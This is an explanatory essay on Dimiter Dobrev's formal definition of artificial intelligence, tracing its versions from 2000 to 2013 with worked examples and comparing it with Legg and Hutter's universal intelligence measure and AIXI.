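# Dimiter Dobrev's Definition of Artificial Intelligence

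## The one-sentence definition, 2000 to 2005

Dimiter Dobrev defines artificial intelligence (AI) as a program "which in an arbitrary world will cope not worse than a human". Dobrev, who works on mathematical logic and AI at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences in Sofia, first published the definition in November 2000 in *AI – What is this*, a two-page popular article for PC Magazine Bulgaria. He wrote a scholarly version in September 2003, according to the dates on his project page, *Artificial Intelligence*. The finished text, *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2004), appeared in volume 19 of the journal Mathematica Balkanica in 2005 and on the preprint server arXiv in October 2012. On the *Home Page of Dimiter Dimitrov Dobrev*, he calls the definition the most significant thing he has made.

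The sentence is short because it leaves most of the explanation to the text around it. Dobrev has to explain what a world is, what coping means, which worlds count and which human sets the standard. He answers the first two questions precisely, but he struggled with the other two for years.

### Intelligence without education

In the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. Dobrev objects that a machine needs an education to pass, because it must know a language and a good deal about how people live. He compares defining intelligence by this test to defining a computer as a box that shows windows and buttons, plays films and comes with some nice games. That definition describes a computer with its software installed, and building a computer from it would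 be much harder than building one from the abstract machine Turing described in 1936.

Dobrev wants to define intellect separately from education. For him, an intellect is something that knows nothing and can learn, so a newborn baby qualifies. People who picture a university professor when they hear the word "intellect" are including decades of schooling.

This is a fair objection to the test, though less so to Turing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the test, also suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, and he likened the child's brain to a blank notebook. Turing saw the child program as a route to the adult one, whereas Dobrev sets out to define the child program itself. The baby is also not quite as blank as Dobrev's argument requires. Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions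 of AI*, grants that humans are born with some knowledge, for instance that pain is bad.

### A world and a life

Dobrev makes three assumptions. The first is that AI is a program, which he bases on Church's thesis, the claim that a program can model any calculating device. The second is that AI is a step device, which at each step receives one symbol from a finite alphabet Σ and sends back one symbol from a finite alphabet Ω. The third is that AI operates in some environment, natural or artificial, which supplies the incoming symbols and changes in response to the outgoing ones. Dobrev calls this environment the world and does not assume that it is itself a program.

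A world consists of a set S of internal states, a starting state s₀ and two functions. World(s, d) gives the next state when the device takes action d in state s. View(s) gives the symbol the device receives in state s. At step i, vᵢ = View(sᵢ) and sᵢ₊₁ = World(sᵢ, dᵢ). Several states may produce the same symbol. Dobrev thinks assuming otherwise would be too strong, since people do not see what is behind their backs.

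For example, a box with a lever has four states: idle, loaded, paying and stinging. The device can pull the lever or wait. From idle, pulling loads the box and waiting leaves it idle. From loaded, waiting leads to paying and pulling again leads to stinging. From paying or stinging, either action returns the box to idle. The device receives "sweet" in the paying state, "shock" in the stinging state, and "blank" in the other two. A program that repeats the cycle pull, wait, pull begins with these six steps.

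| Step | State | Symbol received | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | blank | pull |
| 1 | loaded | blank | wait |
| 2 | paying | sweet | pull |
| 3 | idle | blank | pull |
| 4 | loaded | blank | wait |
| 5 | paying | sweet | pull |

The idle and loaded states look the same from outside, so a program with one fixed reply to "blank" will never get a sweet. It either waits forever or pulls twice and gets a shock. To do better, it has to remember its last action.

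A program's life is the sequence of actions and symbols that results when it runs in a world. Dobrev (2001), in *AI – How does it cope in an arbitrary world*, a sequel to the magazine article, represents all possible lives as a tree that branches at every action, with the received symbols written at the nodes. If two worlds have the same tree, the device cannot tell them apart by any experiment. For example, repainting the inside of the lever box after every sweet would add states to the world without changing the tree. A life is a single path through the tree. A strategy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and many different programs can carry out the same strategy.

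To compare how well programs cope, Dobrev needs a way to rank lives. He marks some symbols in Σ as good and some as bad, and values a life at the number of good symbols minus the number of bad ones. A symbol marked as both adds nothing to the value. The count includes only the symbols the device receives, not its actions or the true states of the world. With sweets good and shocks bad, the life in the table is worth 2 after six symbols. Over the same six symbols, a program that always pulls gets −2, and one that always waits gets 0.

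Dobrev calls this ranking "the meaning of life", and he fixes it beforehand because nobody can expect a device to cope well without telling it what coping well is. He says humans get their meaning of life from instinct and education. In the 2000 article, the good things are Swiss resorts and the bad ones are coal mines. *One talk about the Artificial Intelligence* (2009) applies the same standard to three people. A patient in a vegetative state, in a hospital at a Swiss resort, has the best life. A professor who sees Switzerland only when a conference meets there comes next, and a mafia boss who ends up working in a prison coal mine comes last. Ranking them by money would reverse the order. The definition covers skill in pursuing a goal but not the choice of goal.

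### From arbitrary worlds to good ones

Nobody copes well in every world. If World(s, d) ignores d, actions change nothing and every program has the same life. Such worlds don't harm a definition that compares programs, because all programs tie in them. Dobrev does exclude worlds that have fatal errors or are too complicated for a human being, and he calls the remaining worlds good.

A fatal error is a mistake after which a program can never again do as well as it could have done. Dobrev's example in 2000 was Einstein, whom a bear might have eaten before he worked out relativity. An endless series of chess games has no such errors, because a lost game does not affect the next one.

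The lever box shows why Dobrev needs the exclusion. Imagine two versions of the box in which the shocks, once started, never stop. The first is otherwise unchanged, while in the second, a mirror image, the second pull brings the reward and waiting brings the shocks. A newcomer with a loaded box cannot know which version it has. Whatever a program does then, a person who happens to guess the other way will beat it in one of the two boxes, and a program that never touches the lever will lose to anyone who guesses right. If such worlds counted, a program could be sure of doing no worse than a human only by making the same guesses as the human.

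Dobrev's way of counting does not fit this exclusion very well. In the original box, a program that takes one shock in place of a sweet stays two points behind for the rest of its life, so even that mistake is irreparable by his count. The mistake becomes harmless only if the score is an average over a very long life, which shrinks the two-point gap towards zero. The formal version of October 2005 uses an average.

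Dobrev limits the complexity of the world because, he remarks, for any program there is a world too complicated for it. He doesn't construct such a world, but it is easy to do. Suppose a program P has two possible actions and always responds to the same history in the same way. The world runs a copy of P, feeds it the same symbols, and returns a bad symbol whenever the device acts as the copy would and a good one otherwise. P gets only bad symbols, while a person who tosses a coin gets about as many good ones as bad. P does worse than a human even though the world contains no trap, since every step offers a fresh chance. Every deterministic program has a world like this, so none would satisfy the definition if "arbitrary" were taken literally.

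Excluding worlds that are too complicated for a human solves the problem. Dobrev later defined a world's complexity as the length of its shortest description, and the world built against P must contain a description of P. That world is therefore excluded if P is intricate enough to baffle people, but it remains if P is so simple that a person soon works out how it behaves, in which case P fails, as it should.

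The definition now refers to humans twice, as the standard of performance and as the limit on difficulty. In the abstract of the 2004 paper, Dobrev offers "a formal definition", but in the body he calls it "almost formal" and says only the comparison with a human is still informal. That understates the problem, since in the October sequel, *Formal Definition of AI*, Dobrev (2005) lists more to repair, including the notion of a world without fatal errors and the comparison of infinite lives. His former teacher, the logician Dimiter Skordev, had told him in 2004 that the definition was not formal at all, and that it was unclear how anyone could formalise it.

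### Which human?

At first Dobrev did not think it mattered much whom the program had to match. In *Parallel between definition of chess playing program and definition of AI* (2006), he argues that a chess program that beats the average player is almost the same as one that beats the world champion. The weaker program mainly calculates fewer moves ahead. By 2013 he was using chess to argue nearly the opposite. A program may play better than the champion on one day and worse on another, so "better than a human" does not specify a definite set of programs.

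The 2013 paper also contains a stranger difficulty. The original definition allows an endless life, to leave plenty of time for training, but humans die. Suppose someone works the lever box perfectly for eighty years and gets a sweet at every third step, an average of 1/3 per step. The sweets stop at death, so over an infinite life the average falls to 0, which a program that always waits also achieves. Dobrev concludes that almost any program would satisfy the definition. The lever box supports only a weaker claim, because a program that always pulls averages −1/3 forever, which is worse than the human's 0 if a dead person counts as one who waits. Better results in other worlds might offset this low score, but the definition requires the program to do at least as well as a human in each world.

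Dobrev's remedy is to compare the program with an "abstract human being", who is never sick, tired or bored. This solves the problem, but the comparison cannot be tested directly because nobody can measure an abstract human's score on the lever box.

Dobrev also tried to construct a world in which people would score well and programs would score badly. But such a world can distinguish people from programs only by their actions, so a program that behaves like a human will score like one. The program therefore has to learn Turing's imitation game, and any program that satisfies the definition will pass the Turing test after training. The world also cannot penalize a program forever for a clumsy start, since that would make its early mistakes fatal. Dobrev wavers on whether a program that passes the Turing test also satisfies the definition. He first answers "most likely not", then reasons that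 a program able to pass for human could be trained for any world and would only have to hide its extra intelligence. He concludes that the two definitions are equivalent if the examiner may not punish excessive intelligence.

The example raises a problem that Dobrev does not discuss. A world that can recognise human behaviour must contain a great deal of information about people, so it is very complex when measured by the length of its shortest description. It seems easy to humans only because they have had a lifetime of practice. The test "not too complicated for a human" therefore allows worlds that are easy because of education, even though Dobrev meant to leave education out.

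The one world Dobrev tried on people shows how much depends on training. *AI in arbitrary world* (Dobrev, 2005) describes this world, World 2, a program supplied with Strawberry Prolog, his compiler for the logic programming language Prolog. The player sees five lamps, three checkboxes and a button, which are the interface to a game of tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random. The checkboxes encode eight commands: four move an "eye" around the board, one places a cross under it, one starts a new game, and two only register as bad moves. Two lamps show what is in the cell under the eye, and the others signal victory, loss and bad moves. The board has up to 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, and the player sees one cell at a time, but a patient player can still work things out. For example, if the command "left" is a bad move, the eye must be in the left column.

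Dobrev wrote in 2005 that most people cannot manage this world, though he was sure a reader with enough time could. In 2013 he reported that his students had failed to master a tic-tac-toe world in 45 minutes. He blamed the excessive encoding and the short time, and did not regard the result as reliable. He gives neither the number of students nor their scores. The result is thin evidence about human ability, but it exposes a gap in the definition, which does not specify how long the human may practise. The standard in such a world may be so low after 45 minutes that a program pressing buttons at random would meet it, but it might be close to perfect play after the twenty years that Dobrev allows for understanding the real world.

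Programs designed to learn World 2 from nothing also did badly. Strawberry Prolog's *How to develop AI* reports that the candidate AI programs supplied with the compiler cannot cope well even in its simple example worlds. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program, however, would have no trouble once somebody connected it to the panel.

### Searching for the program

The 2004 paper proposes a mechanical search for AI, and programs of that specialised kind are the main obstacle to it. Every program is a finite text, so a computer can list them all in order of length and give each an exam in turn. The exam uses a finite number of good worlds written by people. A candidate gets time to train in each world and must then reach a set standard, such as at least nine victories for every loss over the next hundred steps.

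Dobrev says the search is useless in practice. Even if the target program were only 200 bits long, there would be about 10⁶⁰ shorter candidates, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. He is interested in whether the search would find the right program if it ever finished.

For any finite exam, a program can be written specially for its worlds that passes the exam but fails everywhere else. Dobrev calls such programs crammers, after students who learn the answers by heart. To exclude them, he makes the worlds numerous and varied and takes the shortest program that passes. Suppose that cramming one world takes 1,000 bits and that a program able to learn any good world takes a million. In an exam with 100 worlds, the crammer needs only 100,000 bits, so the search finds it first. With 10,000 worlds,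 it needs ten million, so the general learner is shorter. This method works only if the worlds have little in common. If an examiner generated all 10,000 from one short recipe, a crammer could pass by storing the recipe.

Even with a well-chosen exam, length alone is not enough. Dobrev conceded in 2013 that a short program can pass every world and still be hopelessly inefficient, with an astronomical amount of computation behind each move, and he now wanted to limit programs in both length and efficiency. He had begun with such a limit. The original article of 2000, which Dobrev (2022) reprints in English in his doctoral thesis *Artificial Intelligence*, caps the time and memory a candidate may use per step. The 2004 paper has no such cap, so a candidate may compute forever before making its first move, and no general method can identify all the candidates that will. The examiner can get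 round them by running many candidates in alternation, a little at a time, but then the first to pass need not be the shortest, because a shorter one may still be running. With the cap, every exam ends, and the search does return the shortest program that passes. Whether that program deserves the name AI depends on the worlds in the exam, and in these years Dobrev still left the choice of worlds to people.

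## The formal version of October 2005

Skordev's complaint that the definition was not formal came from an authority on logic. Soskova and Nikolova call him the founder of mathematical logic in Bulgaria in *Prof. Dimiter Skordev in the Memories of His Contemporaries*. Dobrev took the remark as a challenge and replied with *Formal Definition of AI*, dated 18 October 2005.

Dobrev has to settle what a program is, which worlds have no fatal errors, when one life is better than another, and how much intelligence is enough. He repeatedly proposes a definition, looks for a simple program that satisfies it without deserving the name AI, and then changes the definition. He calls these programs "trivial decisions" (he means trivial solutions) and numbers them TD1 to TD6.

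The paper defines a program as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that follows a finite table of instructions and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Whenever the machine returns to its starting state, it outputs an action and receives the next symbol from the world. Dobrev calls this a big step. The machine may make any finite number of small steps between two big ones. He considers capping that number, much as he had capped computing time in 2000, but decides against it.

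### Endless games

Dobrev found it very difficult to define a world without fatal errors, so he chose a class of worlds that plainly have none. Life in such a world is an infinite series of games. Each game takes at most 1,000 steps and ends in a victory, a loss or a draw, after which the world behaves exactly as it did at the start. The score of a life is

Success = (2 × victories + draws) / (2 × games).

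Five victories, two draws and three losses give a score of 12/20, or 0.6. For an infinite life, Dobrev takes the limit of this score as the number of games grows. In some lives, the score has no limit. In an example Dobrev gave in 2013, a program wins once, loses twice, wins four times, loses eight times, and so on. Its score swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The 2005 formula takes the midpoint of the swings, here 1/2.

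TD1 plays at random until it wins a game and then repeats the winning moves forever. This works because these worlds are deterministic, so the same actions always get the same response. If winning is impossible, however, TD1 goes on playing at random and may miss a draw. TD2 tries every line of play in turn until one wins, and then repeats that line. If none wins, it repeats a draw, and if there are no draws either, no program could have done better.

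Suppose a game lasts three steps and offers two actions, A and B, at each step. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences of actions. If only BAB wins, TD2 tries AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and BAA, wins the sixth game with BAB, and wins every game after that. Even if all five failures are losses, its score is 0.995 after 1,000 games and approaches 1 as the number of games grows. Whichever sequence wins, TD2 fails in at most seven games before finding it.

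With 1,000 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰¹. A program that played a billion billion games per second could need 10²⁸³ seconds to find the winning one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The limit of the average is still 1, because a finite number of losses doesn't affect it over infinitely many games. TD2 therefore copes no worse than anything else, including humans, and satisfies the definition.

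### Adding chance

Dobrev thought it suspicious that such a simple program qualified, and his first remedy was to let worlds contain chance. The same action in the same state may now have several outcomes, each with its own probability, and the program immediately sees which one has occurred. A card dealt face down still fits this condition, because a player cannot tell it from one that the dealer draws when showing it.

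Repeating a winning line no longer guarantees a win, so a program now has to estimate probabilities and use them to choose its moves. Dobrev's rule for this, Max-Sum, works backwards from the end of the game, where a victory is worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. On the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best available move. On the world's turn, it is worth the sum of the values of all possible responses, each multiplied by its probability.

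Chess programs traditionally use a similar rule, Min-Max, which assumes that the opponent will choose the response worst for the program. Dobrev thinks this is the wrong assumption for an arbitrary world, which has no aim of its own. His example is a commuter who walks to the car park each morning although thieves may have taken the car. Suppose driving is worth 1, going straight to the bus is worth 1/2, and finding the car gone and catching a late bus is worth 0. If thieves take the car one day in a hundred, the walk to the car park is worth 0.99 under Max-Sum, so the commuter should make it. Under Min-Max only the worst outcome counts, so the walk is worth 0 and the commuter should go straight to the bus every day.

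In his 2006 chess article, Dobrev suggests that Max-Average would be a better name, and he uses it in the 2024 summary of his doctoral thesis. The article also describes an odd consequence of the rule. Against an opponent who moves at random, the perfect program may leave a drawn position for a losing one, which would be a blunder against a strong player. If a risky move loses to one of thirty replies and wins against the other 29, it is worth 29/30, while a safe draw is worth 1/2.

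TD3 plays at random until it has collected enough statistics and then follows Max-Sum. Dobrev rejects it as impossible because nobody can say when the statistics are sufficient. TD4 follows Max-Sum from the start, using whatever it has learned so far, and occasionally makes an experimental move that departs from the rule. If it experiments in one game out of 100, it loses at most 0.01 of its score. Experimenting in one game out of 10,000 reduces the maximum loss to 0.0001, but learning takes a hundred times as long. Dobrev calls the permitted loss "courage" and notes with surprise that a more cowardly program comes closer to perfection.

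Dobrev could have gone further with a program that experiments only in games 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It would run infinitely many experiments, enough to get every probability right eventually, but the share of games spent on them would shrink to zero. Its score would therefore converge to the best possible score. The problem with the definition was that it assumed an infinite life, in which learning slowly does not lower the final score.

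### A life of a hundred games

TD2 and TD4 show that a program can be nearly perfect in the long run but hopeless for any period that matters. Dobrev wrote in 2013 that a robot that needs a thousand years to learn to sweep the floor is not what anybody means by AI. To avoid this problem, the 2005 paper limits life to 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each. It gives the maximum length of a life as 10,000 steps, but this is a mistake, since 100 × 1,000 is 100,000.

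Success is now the score after those 100 games. There is no separate training period because, as Dobrev later explained, he could not say how long one should last. Every early mistake therefore counts, a rule he summed up as "Learn fast or be eaten".

TD2 still does well in the three-step game, wasting at most seven games and scoring at least 0.93. In a game of 1,000 steps, it can try only 100 of the 10³⁰¹ lines. If it tries them in alphabetical order, all 100 begin with the same 993 actions.

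Cowardice also loses its advantage, because an experiment in the first game can help the program in 99 later ones, though an experiment in the last game cannot help it at all. Dobrev suggests that young people take more risks for the same reason: they have more time to benefit from what they learn. The drawback of a finite life is that the definition depends on how long that life is. A program that is best over 100 games need not be best over 10,000, and Dobrev admits that he would have preferred a definition without such parameters.

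### Counting the worlds

Dobrev also had to decide which worlds to include. If every possible world counted equally, any continuation of a life would be as likely as any other, so experience would be useless and all programs would have the same average score. He argues that people cope because they assume the world is simple, and that they are lost when it is too complicated.

He therefore includes only worlds that a small Turing machine can generate. This machine receives the program's actions and sends back the symbols. Its size is the number of its states plus the number of extra random options in its table, and Dobrev sets the maximum at 20. He calls this maximum the AI's "level of intelligence", and it replaces the human in the original definition. Dobrev assumes that at some level the AI would be more intelligent than a person, but says that nobody can calculate that level.

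Some of these machines would compute forever without sending a symbol. Dobrev keeps them in the test but interrupts any machine that makes more than 800 small steps without an output. The program receives a draw when this happens, or when 1,000 big steps pass without a result. The machine's tape is no longer blank at the start of each new game, so one game can affect the next and fatal errors are possible again. Dobrev accepts this because in a short life even an ordinary mistake may be impossible to repair.

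All the machines count equally, but simple worlds still weigh more because more machines generate them. With five symbols, the minimum under Dobrev's rules, a deterministic machine with 20 states needs 100 instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction specifies one of 20 next states, one of 5 symbols to write and one of 2 directions to move, which makes 200 options. There are therefore 200¹⁰⁰ such machines, or about 10²³⁰.

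If a world needs only 19 states, the machine never enters the twentieth, and the five entries for that state can contain anything. That gives 200⁵, or 320 billion, different tables for the same world. Each additional unneeded state leaves five more entries free.

Dobrev's 2013 claim that a world of the highest complexity has no equivalent machines is wrong, because swapping the names of two states changes the table without changing the world. The starting state is fixed, but the other 19 can exchange names in about 10¹⁷ ways. The following counts allow for this renaming.

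| States the world needs | Free entries in the table | Machines that generate it (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10¹⁷ |
| 19 | 5 | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 50 | 4 × 10¹²⁵ |
| 1 | 95 | 4 × 10²¹⁸ |

Dobrev's conclusion survives the correction. By this count, each state that a world can do without multiplies its weight by at least 16 billion.

The same arithmetic nearly eliminates chance from the test. An extra random option adds one to a machine's size, so a machine with one such option can have only 19 states. With five symbols, the deterministic machines with 20 states outnumber these by about two trillion to one, so a random sample of a million worlds would almost certainly contain none that involve chance. Dobrev noticed that such machines were "many times" fewer but did not calculate the ratio. Chance was his answer to TD2, but in the final definition the short life defeats TD2, with some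 help from the tape, since a line that won one game may fail in the next. In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2019) calls the random machines a futile complication, partly because the leftover symbols on the tape already make games differ.

### The 70% threshold

Dobrev later called a program's average success over all these worlds its IQ. There are finitely many worlds and finitely many strategies for playing 100 games, so at least one strategy has the highest possible average. TD5 calculates such a strategy and plays it. Since the program is not told which world it is in, the best strategy has to use some moves to learn about the world and the rest to succeed in it. TD5 resembles AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, in this respect, but unlike AIXI it is computable.

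Dobrev thought it too restrictive to accept only programs as good as TD5. He considered accepting any program that came within 10 percentage points of TD5's score, but nobody can calculate that score in practice, so the test would be unusable. He settled on a fixed threshold, defining AI as a program that achieves more than 70% average success in the selected worlds.

The 70% threshold is based on Dobrev's unproven assumption that TD5 would score about 80%. If the true figure is below 70%, no program satisfies the definition, and he says he would then lower the threshold. He follows the same steps in the chess article, but there he gives a reason for the 10-point gap. In its second part, *Possible variants of the definition*, he supposes that a perfect chess program would score 80% against a strong, partly random opponent and that a human would do 10% worse, so the 70% in the chess definition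 is an estimate of human performance. He gives no such estimate for AI, and in 2013 he called the choice of 0.7 "largely arbitrary".

Dobrev gives a score of 1/2 to a program that ignores its surroundings, whether it moves at random or always repeats the same move. Symmetry supports this figure. For every machine in the test there is another with victory and loss exchanged, so whatever such a program gains in one world it loses in the other. To qualify as AI, a program has to score at least 0.7, where a perfect score is 1.

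A fixed threshold lets an examiner check a particular program by sampling. The examiner fills in the tables of N machines at random, lets the program play 100 games in each world, and averages the results. Since each result lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√N. With 100 worlds that is 0.05, too large to distinguish a score of 0.72 from one of 0.68. With 10,000 worlds it is 0.005, and a measured score of 0.72 would be convincing. The examiner has to keep the sample secret, or a crammer could pass. The method also requires a program that finishes its moves, so it could never confirm that TD5 itself qualifies.

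### Why TD5 and TD6 are not enough

If the 80% guess is right, TD5 meets the definition of AI, but Dobrev says it is "definitely" not the program he is looking for. It would not make its first move in any reasonable time. It also has no strategy for game 101, because it plans for 100 games and never builds a model of the world it could keep using.

TD6 comes closer to his idea of intelligence. It searches through deterministic Turing machines, shortest first, until it finds one that reproduces its whole life so far. It uses this machine as its model of the world and looks several steps ahead to choose a move, as a chess program does. Dobrev had written a similar program in 1993 to predict the next number in a sequence. That program worked only for very simple models, and the search became unmanageable for machines larger than size five. If random machines were allowed as models, too many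 would fit, and the program would have to estimate how reliable each one was.

Dobrev's main objection to TD6 is that it models the world as a single machine, which the program has to discard and replace if a prediction fails. He wants a model made of many small parts that a program can change one at a time, much as a logician changes a theory by adding or removing an axiom. He had sketched such a model in April 2005 for World 2, the hidden game of tic-tac-toe. In it, a device with three states tracks the column the player's eye is in. A program could discover this device because "left" is always a bad move in one of its states. A similar device tracks the row, and nine more record the contents of the cells, so the program never has to search for a single machine with 19,683 states. Logical formulas express the remaining rules, for example that the opponent never adds two noughts at once.

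This preference fits poorly with the test. Dobrev conceded in 2013 that one usually understands either all of a Turing machine or none of it, and that a complex machine seldom contains simpler regularities that a program could discover separately. A program that learns piece by piece, as he wants, may therefore find little to learn in the worlds he selected. A high score would show that it could cope with random instruction tables, which is quite different from sweeping floors or playing tic-tac-toe.

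Dobrev left out efficiency deliberately, because he wanted first to establish that AI exists. In *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer* (2013), he explains this choice by contrasting mathematicians with engineers. A mathematician who has forgotten his friend Peter's telephone number can prove that he can call Peter, because the set of telephone numbers is finite and he can try them all, but an engineer wants the number itself. In Dobrev's 2009 talk, Peter lives in Sofia and has a seven-digit number, so there are ten million to try. Trying them all at a minute per call would take at most nineteen years, which is far more practical than TD5.

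## The comparison with universal intelligence

While Dobrev was formalising his definition in Sofia, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter were working on the same problem at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, outlined their answer on a conference poster. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the full account. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Dobrev's sentence, but without the human. They then turned it into an equation:

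Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent, π, is a strategy, though it may give a probability for each action instead of choosing one. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next perception. A perception consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter compare the reward to the treats people use to train a dog, which wouldn't understand the task if they explained it in words.

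V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect over an endless life in environment μ. The set E contains every computable environment in which the total reward can never exceed 1. These environments may be random, as long as their probabilities are computable.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a fixed reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a perfect score in a 20-bit environment adds only as much to the total as a score of about 0.001 in a 10-bit one.

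Legg and Hutter use the equation to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one fairly complex environment and fails at trivial tasks elsewhere. It ranks below an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Extending the table to cover the last two steps raises that agent's rank, and also planning two rewards ahead raises it further.

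### A scale and a threshold

| | Dobrev, October 2005 | Legg and Hutter, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | AI or not AI, with the line at 0.7 | A number for every agent, with no line |
| Worlds | Those from machines of size 20 or less | All computable environments with total reward of at most 1 |
| Life | 100 games | Endless |
| Score of a life | Average result of the games | Expected total reward |
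| Why simple worlds count more | More machines generate them | Each extra bit halves the weight |
| Exact score | Computable in principle | Uncomputable |
| Best agent | TD5 | AIXI |

Dobrev complained in 2013 that Legg and Hutter had removed his pass mark, an IQ of 0.7, by not saying what AI is. He was right, but they wanted a measure that could compare anything from a fly to a superintelligence, and a scale suits that purpose better than a pass mark. Dobrev's IQ is also a scale, but he adds the pass mark to define AI.

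Legg and Hutter also keep the worlds with fatal errors that Dobrev had at first excluded. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. The pattern is obvious after twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because nothing in the player's experience suggested a gun. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. In their sum, the same game without the gun is simpler and gets more weight, so saying yes scores higher on average. The two booby-trapped lever boxes cause no problem for a similar reason. An agent that guesses wrong in one box loses some of its score but doesn't fail the definition.

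The difference in computability matters less than it appears to in the table. No program can calculate K for every environment, because it would have to determine which of the shorter candidate programs will run forever. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that longer calculations approach the true value, but we can never tell how close they are. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random and replacing K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Dobrev also has to sample, and his limit of 800 small steps is a cruder way to deal with programs that never return an answer.

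AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, considers every environment that fits its history and weights each one by its simplicity. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Suppose only two environments still fit, both deterministic, one of 10 bits and the other of 12. The simpler one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. Pulling a lever will bring a reward of 0.5 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other, while waiting will bring 0.3 in the simpler one and 1 in the other. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for pulling and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 for waiting, so AIXI waits. TD6 would pull the lever because it plans with the shortest model alone.

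TD5 makes the same kind of calculation over a finite list of machines, so a computer could in principle run it. A computable agent can also come arbitrarily close to AIXI. A table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to step m is a finite program, even though nobody can work out its entries. As m grows, the total reward available after step m shrinks towards zero, so the table's score approaches AIXI's.

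Neither definition takes computing time into account. Dobrev came to see this as a gap, but Legg and Hutter defend it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### Is the sum infinite?

In 2013 Dobrev listed six "striking mistakes" in an earlier version of the measure, from Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). One of them, if correct, would invalidate the whole idea. Dobrev says that the sum is infinite for every agent, because the number of programs grows exponentially with their length. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If each is a program with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the programs of each length have a total weight of 1, so the sum of the weights over all lengths is infinite.

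Legg and Hutter, however, use a reference machine whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 can all be programs. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so there cannot be a fifth program. In general, the weights of prefix-free programs cannot add up to more than 1. If each bit of a string is chosen by tossing a coin, the chance that the string begins with a particular program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, which is the program's weight. No string can begin with two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1. Since the total reward from any environment is also at most 1, an agent's universal intelligence cannot exceed 1.

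The 2006 paper already specifies a prefix machine, so Dobrev's reason fails there too. But a slip in its wording does make the sum infinite, because it describes E as "the space of all programs" that compute suitable environments. Anyone can lengthen a program with instructions that do nothing, so every environment has infinitely many programs. Read literally, the formula counts each environment once per program, each time with the full weight of its shortest program. The 2007 paper removes the problem by summing over the environments themselves. This was clearly the intended meaning in 2006 too, since the paper calls the weights a probability distribution.

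### Is every mistake fatal?

Dobrev's most serious objection is to the limit on total reward. Under this limit an agent's score can rise but never fall, so the only possible mistake is to miss a reward, and a missed reward never comes back. He concludes that every mistake is fatal and that nobody learns from fatal mistakes. The agent may not find out that it missed anything. Success would then depend on luck, which would even out over many worlds, so all programs would be equally intelligent. Dobrev compares this to a mathematics professor whose students believed the professor had a limited supply of A grades, so that it was best to be examined early.

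One of Legg and Hutter's examples illustrates Dobrev's concern. The agent has two actions, up and down, and in round k it receives 2⁻ᵏ if its action differs from the previous one. Each reward is half the size of the one before, so the first three make up 7/8 of the total. An agent that misses those three can never get more than the remaining 1/8, even if it plays perfectly afterwards. If the score were a plain average over 100 rounds, missing the first three would reduce it by 3%.

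Agents can still learn in such an environment, and learning raises their scores. Suppose a twin environment rewards repeating the previous action instead of changing it. In each round, exactly one of the two environments rewards any given action, so an agent that ignores its rewards collects, on average over the pair, half of the available reward. Another agent starts by alternating and switches to repeating if its first attempt earns no reward. It collects everything in the first environment and half in the twin, an average of 3/4. Programs are therefore not all equally intelligent under this measure.

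Other environments do not penalise a slow start. For example, an environment might give a single reward of 1 when the agent first enters the right combination for a lock. Wrong attempts do not reduce the reward, so even a search as slow as TD2 eventually gets all of it. Dobrev's 2005 worlds also stay within the limit on total reward if the agent receives 1/100 for a victory, 1/200 for a draw, and nothing after the hundredth game. The total reward then equals his success score.

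Dobrev's version also penalizes mistakes more than his objection implies. Losing a winnable game in a life of 100 games is already a fatal error, because the best possible score drops from 1 to 0.99. A program that draws a game also doesn't learn whether it could have won. The two versions differ in how much a mistake lowers the score, because Dobrev counts every game equally, while Legg and Hutter let the weighting vary by environment. Dobrev is right that some of their environments reward a lucky start far more than later skill. A reward rule as simple as 2⁻ᵏ takes few bits to describe, so such environments have significant weight in the sum.

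To fix this, he proposes replacing the total of the rewards with their average. But over an endless life, an average would again give the highest scores to slow learners like TD2, which is the problem that had led him to give up endless lives himself.

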